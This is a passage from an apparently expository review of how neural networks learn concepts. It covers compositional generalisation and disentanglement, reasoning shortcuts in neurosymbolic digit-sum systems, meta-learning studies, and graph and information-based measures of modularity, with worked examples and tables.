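The models did succeed when the withheld combinations involved factors that affect different parts of the image. After training without any combination of warm-coloured floors and cold-coloured walls, they could reconstruct rooms that had both. Montero and colleagues call such factors *non-interactive*. A model can learn the floor pixels and the wall pixels separately, so it never has to learn how the two factors combine. Shape and position are *interactive*, because whether a given pixel is white depends on both.

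This may explain some of the earlier reports of success. One decoder designed to encourage disentanglement had passed a test that withheld circles from the middle of the image. The same kind of decoder failed when Montero and colleagues added a second shape and withheld only squares from the middle.

### How separated factors get mixed again

Separate codes in one layer do not oblige later layers to keep them separate. Consider a decoder with one input for each shape and one for each side of the image, trained on left-hand squares, left-hand ellipses and right-hand ellipses. Each input is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. A unit in the next layer receives all of them, so it can compute

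*h* = max(0, ellipse + right − 1)

This unit is active only for right-hand ellipses. A decoder with one such unit for each training combination, each connected to the pixels of the matching picture, reproduces the training set perfectly. It has no general rule for drawing a shape in a given place, and learning one would not reduce the training error.

A right-hand square activates none of these units, so the decoder draws nothing. If the units respond more broadly, the ones for left-hand squares and right-hand ellipses both become partly active, and the decoder blends the two pictures.

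In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of blending. Their networks received the horizontal and vertical coordinates (*x*, *y*) of a soft round spot through separate inputs and had to draw it. Training left out a square region in the middle of the image, but every value of *x* and every value of *y* still appeared in training. Given coordinates in the missing region, the networks typically drew several spots. The output was roughly the sum of two drawings, one for the right *x* with an averaged *y* and one for the right *y* with an averaged *x*.

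To find where the coordinates became mixed, Liang and colleagues scored each layer by

factorisation = 1 − |*g*ₓᵧ| / (|*g*ₓₓ| + |*g*ᵧᵧ|)

Here *g*ₓᵧ is the dot product of two lists, one describing how the layer's activity changes when *x* changes slightly, and the other how it changes when *y* does. *g*ₓₓ and *g*ᵧᵧ are the dot products of each list with itself. The score is 1 if the effects of *x* and *y* are orthogonal, which is Simon and colleagues' condition applied to a layer instead of an image. It falls to 0.5 if the effects are parallel and equally strong.

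The score declined through the layers, usually gradually. It dropped faster in shallow networks that received each coordinate as a single number, perhaps because they had to turn two numbers into an image in very few steps. The task doesn't require this mixing in the final image, because moving a round spot sideways and moving it upwards have orthogonal effects on the pixels. A network that drew the spot correctly would score 1 there, except near the edges.

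### Two remedies and what they assume

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the networks generalise. The first changed the architecture and the training objective. Each value of *x* and each value of *y* had its own image-sized grid of numbers, and penalties favoured grids that used only a few simple patterns. The grids developed stripes, vertical for each *x* and horizontal for each *y*, which the network could combine in the missing region. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones.

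The second remedy changed the training data by adding pictures of single stripes, each of which shows one coordinate without the other. When trained only on stripes, a network drew a plus sign at new positions because it added the two stripes together. After it had also seen some spots outside the missing region, it learned to draw only the place where the stripes cross.

The stripes also reduced the amount of data needed. For images *N* pixels wide, the number of training images needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly as *N*³ when networks were trained only on spots, but in proportion to *N* with stripes.

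Whoever supplies the stripes must know that *x* and *y* are the factors and be able to draw one without the other. That is easy for coordinates, but nobody can draw a square without a size or a position. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a toy and don't claim that either remedy works everywhere.

A stricter approach limits what the decoder can compute. An additive decoder, which sums a separate picture for each factor, makes a definite prediction for an unseen pair of values. If *a* and *a*′ are two values of the first factor, *b* and *b*′ are two values of the second, and *x*(*a*, *b*) is the resulting image, then

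*x*(*a*′, *b*′) = *x*(*a*′, *b*) + *x*(*a*, *b*′) − *x*(*a*, *b*)

Three familiar images therefore determine the fourth. For floor and wall colours the result is exactly right, because the unwanted floor and wall cancel out. For shape and position it is wrong, because the predicted right-hand square is a left-hand square plus a right-hand ellipse, minus a left-hand ellipse. The additive decoder guarantees correct extrapolation only for images that are sums, so the guarantee excludes most of the cases where Montero and colleagues' models failed.

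A looser restriction can handle some interactions. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, built networks of the form

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *χ*(*ψ*₁(*x*₁) + *ψ*₂(*x*₂))

Each input has its own channel, *ψ*₁ or *ψ*₂, and a shared part, *χ*, processes the sum of the channels' outputs. The target was a two-dimensional bell curve, which has this form because it depends only on *x*₁² + *x*₂². The networks were trained on regions where the inputs have the same sign and tested on regions where the signs differ. Networks restricted to this form usually did about as well in the test regions as in the training ones, while fully connected networks did much worse.

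The restriction made the right answer much more likely, though two or three runs out of 20 still found a different function that fitted the training regions equally well but had a ridge in the test regions. The restriction also limits the network to functions of this form, so a designer has to know something about how the factors combine.

Yi and colleagues generalise this point to models whose concepts vary between conditions. Two models can match the data in every observed condition and still disagree about a new one. They are certain to agree only if their concepts are related in the new condition in the same way as in the observed ones, and this has to follow from assumptions about the models.

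### Can an entangled model generalise?

Perfect disentanglement is clearly not enough, but it could still be necessary. One reason for doubt comes from correlated data. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on images in which two factors tended to rise and fall together, such as an object's size and the angle of view. They set the probability of each pair of values by

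p(*c*₁, *c*₂) ∝ exp(−(*c*₁ − *αc*₂)² / 2*σ*²)

where *α* puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller *σ* gives a stronger correlation. At their strongest setting, *σ* = 0.2 of the full range, a pair with one factor at its minimum and the other at its maximum was about 270,000 times less likely than a perfectly matched pair.

The usual VAE methods failed to separate the correlated factors. Of 180 models trained on one strongly correlated dataset, even the one with the best disentanglement score had two latent variables that each mixed size and angle. This is the same problem as with "apple" and "red". Träuble and colleagues prove that a VAE with an independent prior can match correlated data exactly only if it entangles the factors. Using a few labels after training could correct the entanglement, and so could training on pairs of images that share some factors.

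Yet Träuble and colleagues found that the entangled models could still generalise to combinations outside the training data. They gave examples rather than a measured success rate, so the evidence is limited. Entangled models also passed Montero and colleagues' easiest test, but the test images' similarity to the training images could explain that result.

Recent work on larger models gives a more precise idea of what might be necessary. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study image encoders whose output goes to a linear classifier. They ask what properties the encoder must have for a classifier trained on only some combinations of concepts to recognise every concept in all combinations. They also require the classifier to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it was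 trained on.

For *k* yes-or-no concepts, one of their results allows training sets of just *k* + 1 combinations, a starting combination and *k* others that each change one concept. With ten concepts, that is 11 combinations out of 1,024. Under standard training, success from every such set implies that the representation of a combination *c* is a sum with one part per concept:

*z*(*c*) = *u*₁(*c*₁) + *u*₂(*c*₂) + … + *uₖ*(*cₖ*)

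Changing one concept must also move the representation in a direction orthogonal to that of any other concept's change. In these representations, "square" would make the same contribution whether the square is red or blue.

Uselis and colleagues found that this structure is partly present in CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text, and in DINO, which learns from images without labels. Models with more of it did better on unseen combinations, but this correlation doesn't show that the structure causes the success. The proof also covers an ideal that no real model meets exactly. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which tested both newly trained and pretrained models, also reports that such linear structure often emerges during training. Models like CLIP still often fail on unusual combinations, such as a person sitting on a cat.

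This requirement is weaker than disentanglement in the usual sense. The rotated coordinates *u*₁ and *u*₂ mix position and colour but satisfy it, because each factor moves the representation in its own direction and the two directions are orthogonal. A linear classifier can recover position from them as easily as from the original coordinates. Giving each factor its own latent variable is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compositional generalisation. A linear classifier probably needs factors it can recover independently, and a model that draws or acts also needs later layers that combine those factors by a rule that holds outside the training data.

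We still don't know whether such a model would generalise as people do. Montero and colleagues' comparison with people is plausible, but they didn't give people the same test.

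## Can concepts be learned from the tasks that use them?

Labelling every concept is laborious, and Montero and colleagues found that even full labels didn't make encoders recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. Another approach is to label only a final answer that depends on the concepts, and let the model learn the concepts as intermediate steps. The hope is that a model can't reliably get the answer right without getting the steps right.

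The clearest tests use neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules. Like Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, they compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), but a person writes *f* as a fixed rule, and nobody labels the concepts. Training adjusts only *g*, the network that predicts the concepts from the input, until the final answers are right.

### Reading digits from their sums

In the standard example, the input is two images of handwritten digits, the rule *f* is addition, and the only label is the sum of the digits. For images of a 2 and a 3, the label is 5, and the network has to assign a digit to each image so that the two add up to 5.

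Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a version with only four kinds of training example:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

Suppose the network looks at each image separately and can answer with any digit from 0 to 4. The first sum forces it to read 0 correctly, and the second then settles 1. If it reads a 2 as *a*, it has to read a 3 as 5 − *a* and a 4 as 6 − *a*. All of these stay between 0 and 4 only if *a* is 2, 3 or 4, so three readings fit:

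| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong reading A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong reading B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both wrong readings give the correct sum for every training example, and would also do so for new images of the same four pairs. But for 3 + 4, reading A gives 5 and reading B gives 3.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to the subject by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), calls this a reasoning shortcut. The system gives accurate answers that comply with the rule, but it attaches the wrong meanings to the concepts. The digit reader may be using exactly the right features of the image but mapping them to the wrong concepts, unlike Pochinkov's classifier, which sorted by colour instead of shape.

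Marconato and colleagues give a more serious example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. But if engineers later reuse it in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road, because it relies on the network's wrong "red light" concept.

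A system can satisfy a rule without learning the concept behind it. Takemura and Inoue describe a digit classifier that gets no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The classifier can obey this rule by never calling a rotated image a 9, but then it learns nothing about 6s from the rule.

### How many wrong readings are there?

Marconato and colleagues count reasoning shortcuts by listing every reading the network could learn and checking which ones always give the right answer. Let *t* be the true concept values behind an input, such as (2, 3), and let *α*(*t*) be the values that the network reports. Then

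number of shortcuts = (number of readings *α* with *f*(*α*(*t*)) = *f*(*t*) for every *t* in the training data) − 1

The 1 in the formula stands for the correct reading. The formula assumes that each input shows its concepts unambiguously and that each combination of concepts has one right answer. It also counts only fixed readings, although a network could hedge between several. For the usual probabilistic systems, a count of zero rules out hedged shortcuts too.

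The number of shortcuts can be large even when the training data cover every case. Suppose the answer is the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The combinations 00 and 11 give the same answer, so a network that sees both bits together can output either 00 or 11 for each of them. That allows 2 × 2 = 4 readings of this pair, and 01 and 10 likewise allow 4. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 readings in total, one is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts.

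With complete data, an answer shared by *M* combinations multiplies the number of readings by *M*ᴹ. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so the sum 9 alone contributes a factor of ten billion. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concludes that final answers alone can't, in general, identify the correct concepts. More data of the same kind would not help, because the wrong readings fit any amount of it.

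### Processing each object separately

A network that sees both digits at once can report them in the wrong order. The sum is the same in either order, so training doesn't penalise the swap. The network could even report "9 and 0" for every pair that adds up to 9.

Separate processing prevents this by applying the same network to each image alone. The report for the left image can then depend only on that image, so the network can't report the right-hand digit in its place. The network also has to read a digit the same way whatever it is paired with. With Takemura and Inoue's four sums, a network that takes whole pairs as input has 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 possible readings. Separate processing leaves only the three in the table, because the network has to read 0 the same way in both sums that contain it, and likewise 2.

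For the XOR of two bits, separate processing reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. With three bits, this shortcut also disappears, because flipping all three changes the answer. In the XOR experiments of *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), every system learned shortcuts when no remedy was applied, and separate processing avoided them all.

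If training includes every pair of digits, a network that processes each digit separately has no shortcuts for addition, because the doubles (0 + 0, 1 + 1, up to 9 + 9) all have different sums. Marconato and colleagues review a theorem that extends this to imperfect networks. For *k* objects, the error rate on concepts is at most roughly a constant times the *k*-th root of the error rate on answers. With two digits, a network that gets 1% of the sums wrong could therefore still misread something like 10% of the digits.

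The designer has to know that the input consists of separate objects and be able to split it into them. This is trivial for two images of digits, but a street scene needs hand-drawn boxes around the objects or a detector, which makes its own mistakes. Even then, the network could classify every pedestrian as a red light, because it can confuse the two while processing each object separately.

### More sums, more tasks and reconstruction

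Marconato and colleagues' smallest example shows what the other remedies can do. The training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the network can report any digit from 0 to 9. It can read the 4 in ten ways, each of which determines its reading of the 5, and the 3 in six ways, each of which determines its reading of the 2. This gives 60 readings. Separate processing doesn't reduce them, because the two sums have no digit in common. Working through the possibilities gives these totals:

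| Training signal | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums and reconstruction of the images | 36 |
| The sums and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Extra sums work best in this case. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, which settles 4 and 3, and then 2. But extra examples only help if the rule treats the confused concepts differently in some of them. In the driving example, a training set with every possible combination of pedestrians and lights would still allow the confusion, because the rule always treats pedestrians and red lights alike. Someone would have to change the rule, for instance by adding that red and green lights never appear together. A network that labeled pedestrians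 as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appeared with a green light.

Extra tasks on the same images help if they depend on different aspects of the concepts. Knowing which digit is larger rules out reading 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, but still allows 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Products are more informative. Besides the intended reading, only three others give both the right sums and the right products. They exchange 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both, which is possible because addition and multiplication ignore order. Marconato and colleagues overlook these three and write that only the intended reading fits. Combining the products with the comparison rules them out too. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, three systems learned wrong digits when trained on addition alone, but recovered almost all the digits when trained jointly on addition and multiplication.

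Reconstruction requires the system to redraw each image from its reading, as an autoencoder does. This prevents it from giving two different digits the same name. It therefore rules out readings A and B in the earlier table, because A uses "3" for both 2 and 4, and B uses "1" for both 1 and 3. It can't rule out a reading that only shuffles the names, because a network that calls every 4 "3" can still redraw a 4, provided it doesn't call anything else "3". Reconstruction is also much harder for street scenes, where redrawing a pedestrian means first separating the person from the background.

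Takemura and Inoue report that their system reduces reasoning shortcuts by tying each network output directly to one logical statement. In their worked example, however, one rule is that if the sum is 5, the digits must be 2 and 3. Each of the four sums in the example comes from only one pair of digits, so the rules supply the same information as labels on the digits.

Without concept labels, one can at least look for signs of trouble by training several systems and comparing their readings. If the task allows many shortcuts, the systems will probably settle on different ones. But as with sparse autoencoders, agreement between systems doesn't prove that their readings are right. If a system has learned the right concepts and only shuffled their names, a person can correct the names afterwards by checking a few examples of each concept. That doesn't work for readings A and B, because they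 merge digits that people keep apart.

### When the network also learns the rule

In an ordinary network nobody supplies the rule *f*, so the network has to learn it as well as the concepts. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are an even digit followed by an even one, odd followed by odd, and odd followed by even. A system could represent every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second value from the first. It would get 0, 0 and 1, which is right in all three cases. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, which is missing from the training data, it would answer −1 instead of 1.

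These joint shortcuts can far outnumber ordinary ones, and the remedies are less effective against them. Labelling the concepts can make the readings accurate, but the network may still learn the wrong rule.

Large pretrained models might avoid some of this because they train on many tasks. Matching millions of pictures to their captions, for example, probably requires a model to keep colour and shape apart. Marconato and colleagues find this plausible but cite evidence that such models still fail to recognise some basic visual concepts.

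### Learning a new language from 14 examples

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, varies the tasks further by training a network on thousands of small ones, called episodes. Each episode requires the network to work out something new from a few examples. A fixed answer to one episode doesn't help with the next, so training rewards learning what the episodes have in common.

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) used this method to address an old claim by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that neural networks can't combine familiar parts systematically, as people do. Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles that showed its meaning. Some words stood for a colour and others were functions. For example, if "dax" means one red circle and "fep"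 means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. The participants then had to produce the circles for ten new instructions.

The network was a standard transformer. Each training episode had its own randomly generated grammar, so the network had to infer the meanings of the words from the examples in that episode. Its weights stayed fixed during the final test. The network from the most systematic of ten training runs got every instruction right when the researchers took its most probable answer. The table compares people's answers with answers sampled from that network's output probabilities.

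| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turn each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on one function that keep the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The similar overall scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answers to some training questions with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do* reported that the network began to make these errors after it was shown examples of them.

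Lake and Baroni also trained a version only on correct answers. They scored each model by the log-likelihood of the human responses, where a number closer to zero means a better prediction. Random guessing scored −1,926.5, the version trained only on correct answers scored −496.9, and the version that also learned from typical errors scored −358.1. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came without training on typical errors. But a hand-written program with the correct grammar and the same human biases scored −357.2, so the neural network had no advantage in this task.

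In another task, 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Lake and Baroni trained the network on some participants' responses and tested it on the rest. It scored −693.1, much better than the −1,218.3 of the version trained only on correct answers. This shows that a transformer can learn human biases from human data, but the biases didn't emerge from the tasks alone.

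The ability to combine words is better evidence for learning from tasks, because it also appeared without the built-in errors. But Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the method "doesn't automatically handle unpracticed forms of generalization". On standard benchmarks, the network did very well with new words and new combinations of words but failed on longer sequences.

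*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* later found similar behaviour with combinations of colours and animals. After meta-learning, a network could handle combinations missing from its examples. Like people, it also learned a rule-based task better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Thousands of visual tasks

Researchers can generate rules for language-like puzzles by the thousand, but this is harder for everyday visual concepts. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to the image-and-text model CLIP and made a task from each resulting feature. One feature responds to small animals, for instance, and another to items made of fabric. An image was a positive example if the feature was active, and the strength of the activity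 gave a graded answer. This produced 7,251 training tasks on about 118,000 photographs.

In each episode, a small transformer saw 120 images, about half of them positive. For each image, it predicted whether the feature was active and how strongly, then received the correct strength before the next prediction. It had to work out from this feedback which concept the episode was about. One of four existing encoders (CLIP, SigLIP2, DINOv3 or MAE), whose weights stayed fixed, first processed each image. A linear layer then reweighted and mixed the encoder's features before passing them to the transformer. After training, Demircan and colleagues tested only the linear layer's output, one image at a time.

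They then tested whether the new representations predicted human behaviour better than the encoders' original ones. In the largest test, 12,340 people had picked the odd one out of three pictures, making about 4.7 million choices in total. The new representations predicted these choices better for all four encoders, with a probability above 99% in each case. In a second odd-one-out dataset, with 448 people, the new representations were clearly better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

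Two further tests used data from people learning a hidden rule by trial and error. In the first, 91 people learned to sort pictures into two categories, for example by whether an object was metallic. The new representations predicted their choices better for all four encoders, though with a probability of only 94% for SigLIP2. In the second, 82 people learned which of two pictures brought the higher reward. The new representations predicted their choices better for DINOv3 and MAE but made no clear difference for SigLIP2 and CLIP. These probabilities measure our confidence that the new representations describe more participants better, not the size of the improvement.

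Exposure to the tasks doesn't fully explain the gains. Demircan and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it never had to infer which task it was doing. The meta-learned representations predicted behaviour better than this model's did in 20 of 24 comparisons. In brain scans of three people, they also better predicted activity in all the higher visual areas tested.

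The kind of task also seemed to matter. Behaviour was generally less human-like with tasks made from CLIP's raw activity, without the sparse autoencoder, or with tasks from an earlier layer of CLIP, where features respond to textures and parts of objects. But these comparisons also used fewer tasks (768 for the raw activity and 499 for the earlier layer, compared with 7,251), so part of the difference may come from the smaller variety of tasks. For brain activity, the kind of task made no consistent difference.

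The tested layer is linear, so it can't add information that the encoder lacked. The encoders already contained the necessary information, and training gave the features that matter for these tasks more weight in judging similarity. This is useful, but it isn't the same as learning a concept from scratch.

### Do tasks specify concepts?

Demircan and colleagues used no human similarity judgements or brain recordings in training, and in that sense they describe it as free of supervision from human data. But their tasks were built from the features of CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, most of them written by people. The training signal also included whether and how strongly a given feature applied to each image. This is concept supervision, although a model produced the labels and nobody had to name the concepts. They acknowledge that their tasks depend on the kinds of concepts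 CLIP can represent.

Choosing tasks is therefore a way of specifying concepts, though usually only in part. A task specifies which distinctions affect the answer and leaves the others open, and the number of reasoning shortcuts measures how much it leaves open. Lake and Baroni describe their method as "specifying the desired behaviour through high-level guidance and/or direct human examples". The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* similarly says that training on a range of tasks gives a network a "prior" over tasks, or an expectation about what new ones will be like. Training goals that vary in a modular way also carry information about concepts, since someone decides which subproblems the goals share.

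Specifying concepts through tasks can take much less work than labelling them. A few well-chosen sums can replace labels on thousands of digits, and one grammar generator can produce any number of episodes. But it is hard to know when the tasks are sufficient. To count the remaining shortcuts, a designer needs a list of the concepts and an understanding of how the answers depend on them, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Marconato and colleagues consider the efficient design of such tasks an open problem.

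Demircan and colleagues leave open the possibility that tasks might instead come from a learner's interactions with the physical world. Nobody would then have to choose the concepts, but the learner would still learn only the distinctions its tasks required. If it always had to stop for both pedestrians and red lights, and never had to treat them differently, its tasks would not require it to tell them apart.

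## Why might modularity bring human-like concepts, and how is it measured?

A learner that takes its tasks from the physical world might acquire human concepts if the world changes in separable pieces. A project that began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, developed this idea into an argument about modularity. Its members were looking for selection theorems, which are results about which designs a process such as evolution or training will favour. Pochinkov had suggested the link between modularity and human concepts only as an intuition, and the project's argument gives reasons for it.

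Modularity might bring human-like concepts because the world consists of parts that affect one another through small summaries, such as temperature. Circumstances tend to change one part at a time. A learner with matching parts only has to adjust one of them after such a change, so it adapts faster than a learner in which everything depends on everything else. Evolution or training would therefore favour learners whose modules match the summaries, which people also use as concepts.

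### How strong is the argument?

The claim about small summaries is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is well supported for gases but not for most everyday concepts. The claim that circumstances change one part at a time is plausible for many features of an environment. A population of animals may face colder weather on the same terrain, or rougher ground in the same climate, so it helps if keeping warm and moving depend on separate parts of the body. But some features change together, as temperature and steepness do between plains and mountains.

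Modular networks may adapt faster to a new task because fewer weights have to change. In a non-modular network, a new task may require new values for nearly all the weights. If only one module has to change, and it holds a tenth of the weights, training has a tenth as many numbers to search over. The project's members used this idea to define a modular change of task as one for which there are two networks, one good at each task, that differ only inside a single module.

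A commenter found a flaw in this definition. Large networks often need only about a tenth of their weights for a task, so one can call that tenth the module, and every pair of tasks then meets the definition. Even if a modular solution exists, training may not find it. A non-modular network might switch between two particular tasks with even fewer changes, and repeated training on those two tasks would favour it.

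The step from modules to human concepts has the least support. Modules would match whatever changed separately during training, which may not be what people think of as separate. In Simon and colleagues' example of a ball on a field, if the ball's distance and angle varied independently, modules for distance and angle would adapt fastest, even if the people watching thought in terms of left and right. The project's members asked whether a network's modules correspond to concepts people understand, and left the question open. They guessed that a network's abstractions might literally be modules inside it, but admitted this was naive.

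### Structure without function, and function without structure

Testing the argument requires measuring modularity, a word with two meanings. A network is structurally modular if it divides into parts with many connections inside each part and few between them. It is functionally modular if each part does a distinct job that can be reused.

Parts of a network can be separate in structure without differing in function, or the reverse. Two identical digit classifiers with no connections between them are separate in structure but do the same job. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction. They did not divide the network into parts, and both operations used the same input and output units. Yet in the hidden layers, addition and multiplication relied largely on different weights.

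### Scoring a graph

The usual measure of structural modularity treats a network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Newman and Girvan introduced it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. For a given division into modules,

*Q* = Σₛ [*lₛ*/*L* − (*dₛ*/2*L*)²]

Here *L* is the number of edges in the graph, *lₛ* is the number inside module *s*, and *dₛ* is the number of edge ends attached to the module's nodes. The first term is the share of edges inside the module, and the second is the share expected if the edge ends were joined at random. Without the second term, putting every node in one module would always get the top score.

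Suppose nodes A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one edge joins C to D. The graph has seven edges and 14 edge ends. Each triangle has three internal edges and seven edge ends, so *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.357. Dividing the nodes differently gives much lower scores:

| Modules | Edges inside modules | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, E, F | 6 of 7 | 0.357 |
| A, C, E and B, D, F | 2 of 7 | −0.214 |
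| All six nodes together | 7 of 7 | 0 |

*Q* can't exceed 1, and Newman and Girvan found values of about 0.3 to 0.7 in networks with strong community structure.

When nobody knows the modules in advance, researchers search for the division with the highest *Q*. The search itself inflates the score. As *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* explains, even a random network can score highly because the algorithm looks for its best division. Sparse networks are especially likely to contain accidental clusters. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, which compares 117 species of bacteria, therefore uses a normalised score that Kashtan and colleagues developed:

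*Qₘ* = (*Q* − *Q*ᵣₐₙ) / (*Q*ₘₐₓ − *Q*ᵣₐₙ)

*Q*ᵣₐₙ is the average best score of randomly rewired versions of the graph, and *Q*ₘₐₓ is the highest score possible with the same number of edges at each node. The six nodes can be wired in 54 ways without changing how many edges each node has. The best scores of these 54 graphs average 0.185, so a search would find about half of the 0.357 in a random graph of this kind. None of the 54 graphs scores above 0.357, so *Qₘ* is 1.

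### How many modules are there?

*Q* relies on its formula for chance to compare divisions into different numbers of modules, which some other scores can't do. Fowler tried to remove this limitation in *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a 2022 project that Wentworth supervised. The project starts from the normalised cut, or n-cut, which adds up the share of each module's edge ends that belong to edges leaving the module. A low n-cut means the modules are well separated, but the total tends to rise with the number of modules.

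Fowler's example is a pack of 52 cards, with an edge between any two cards of the same suit or value. Each card has edges to the 12 other cards of its suit and the three others of its value. Dividing the pack into four suits gives an n-cut of 4 × 3/15 = 0.8 (Fowler gives 0.2, which is the figure for one suit). Dividing it into 13 values gives 13 × 12/15 = 10.4. Putting all the cards in one pile gives 0, so choosing the lowest n-cut doesn't identify a useful division.

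Fowler proposed looking for numbers of modules that have exactly one best division. Four qualifies because only the division by suit achieves the minimum, while two does not because there are three equally good ways to pair up the suits. The idea is that a natural division takes little information to communicate, and when there is only one best division, the number of modules is enough to identify it.

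Fowler lists 1, 4, 13 and 52 as the natural numbers for the pack, which would pick out both suits and values. But 13 fails the test, because keeping three suits whole and splitting the fourth into a group of four cards and nine single cards also gives 13 modules with an n-cut of 3 × 0.2 + 0.8 + 9 = 10.4. The method therefore finds suits but misses values, although card players use both concepts all the time.

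The rule also doesn't yet work for neural networks, whose connections vary in strength. Tiny differences in strength almost always make one division slightly better than the rest, so nearly every number of modules would count as natural. Fowler acknowledged this problem but didn't solve it. A commenter added that other rules, such as choosing the number of modules that makes their sizes most equal, could also pick out divisions that take little information to communicate, and that nothing yet showed why the original rule was the right one.

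### What the graph leaves out

Turning a neural network into a graph discards much of the information about what the network does. Researchers usually make each unit a node and use the size of each weight as the strength of an edge. Suppose two units always have the same activity, and a unit in the next layer multiplies one by 5 and the other by −5. The two contributions cancel, so that unit gets no information from either, but the graph still has two strong edges.

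Biases cause a similar error. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs before computing its output. If a unit computes max(0, 3*x* − 10) and *x* never exceeds 1, its output is always 0. Its connections still count towards *Q*, because the score doesn't take the −10 into account.

Single units may also be the wrong building blocks. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept may correspond to a direction across many units, as with the features that sparse autoencoders extract. The AI Safety Camp project therefore considered defining modules as subspaces of the activity instead of groups of units. Csordás and colleagues instead looked at individual weights, because two computations can share a unit while using entirely different weights.

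*Q* can mislead even when it is computed from what the units do instead of how they connect. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained more than 300 networks to read handwritten digits and applied *Q* to the similarity between units. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, raised the score more than the other training penalties did, although they had expected it to lower the score by spreading each job over many units. Units had become near-copies of one another, probably so that one could supply the same information when another was switched off. The copies formed clear clusters, but Lange and colleagues conclude that these have little to do with modules in the ordinary sense.

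They also grouped the units by what makes them respond and, separately, by how they affect the output. The two groupings hardly agreed, so units that respond to the same feature of the world need not act together in producing the answer. Looking for a module that represents "rectangle" could therefore lead to different units than looking for a module that the network uses to answer "rectangle".

### Counting information instead of connections

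The AI Safety Camp project proposed measuring how much information parts of a network exchange. An obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the activity of one part, *B*, reveals about the activity of another, *C*:

I(*B*; *C*) = Σ P(*b*, *c*) log₂ [P(*b*, *c*) / (P(*b*) P(*c*))]

This already improves on counting connections. A unit that registers only whether a signal is above zero receives one bit if the signal is above zero half the time, but only 0.47 bits if the signal is above zero 90% of the time, however large the weight is.

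Unfortunately, mutual information can make two separate modules look connected, because what they represent can be correlated even if they exchange no information. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture with one set of units and the shadows with a completely separate set. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts are correlated. If half the pictures contain a duck, and shadows appear in 90% of those but only 10% of the others, then knowing whether there is a duck provides 0.53 bits about whether there is a shadow.

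Subtracting the information that both parts share with the picture always leaves zero, even when one part depends heavily on the other, because the picture determines everything that happens inside an ordinary network. In practice, though, a part can benefit from a result it could in principle have computed itself. For example, someone who learns that 659,011,734,457 is 31 × 53 × 401,102,699 has gained something useful, although the number alone determines its factors.

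The proposed solution is to intervene. Researchers first run the network normally and record how often *B* takes each value. They then run it again, but force *B* to take values drawn at those frequencies regardless of the picture, and record what *C* does:

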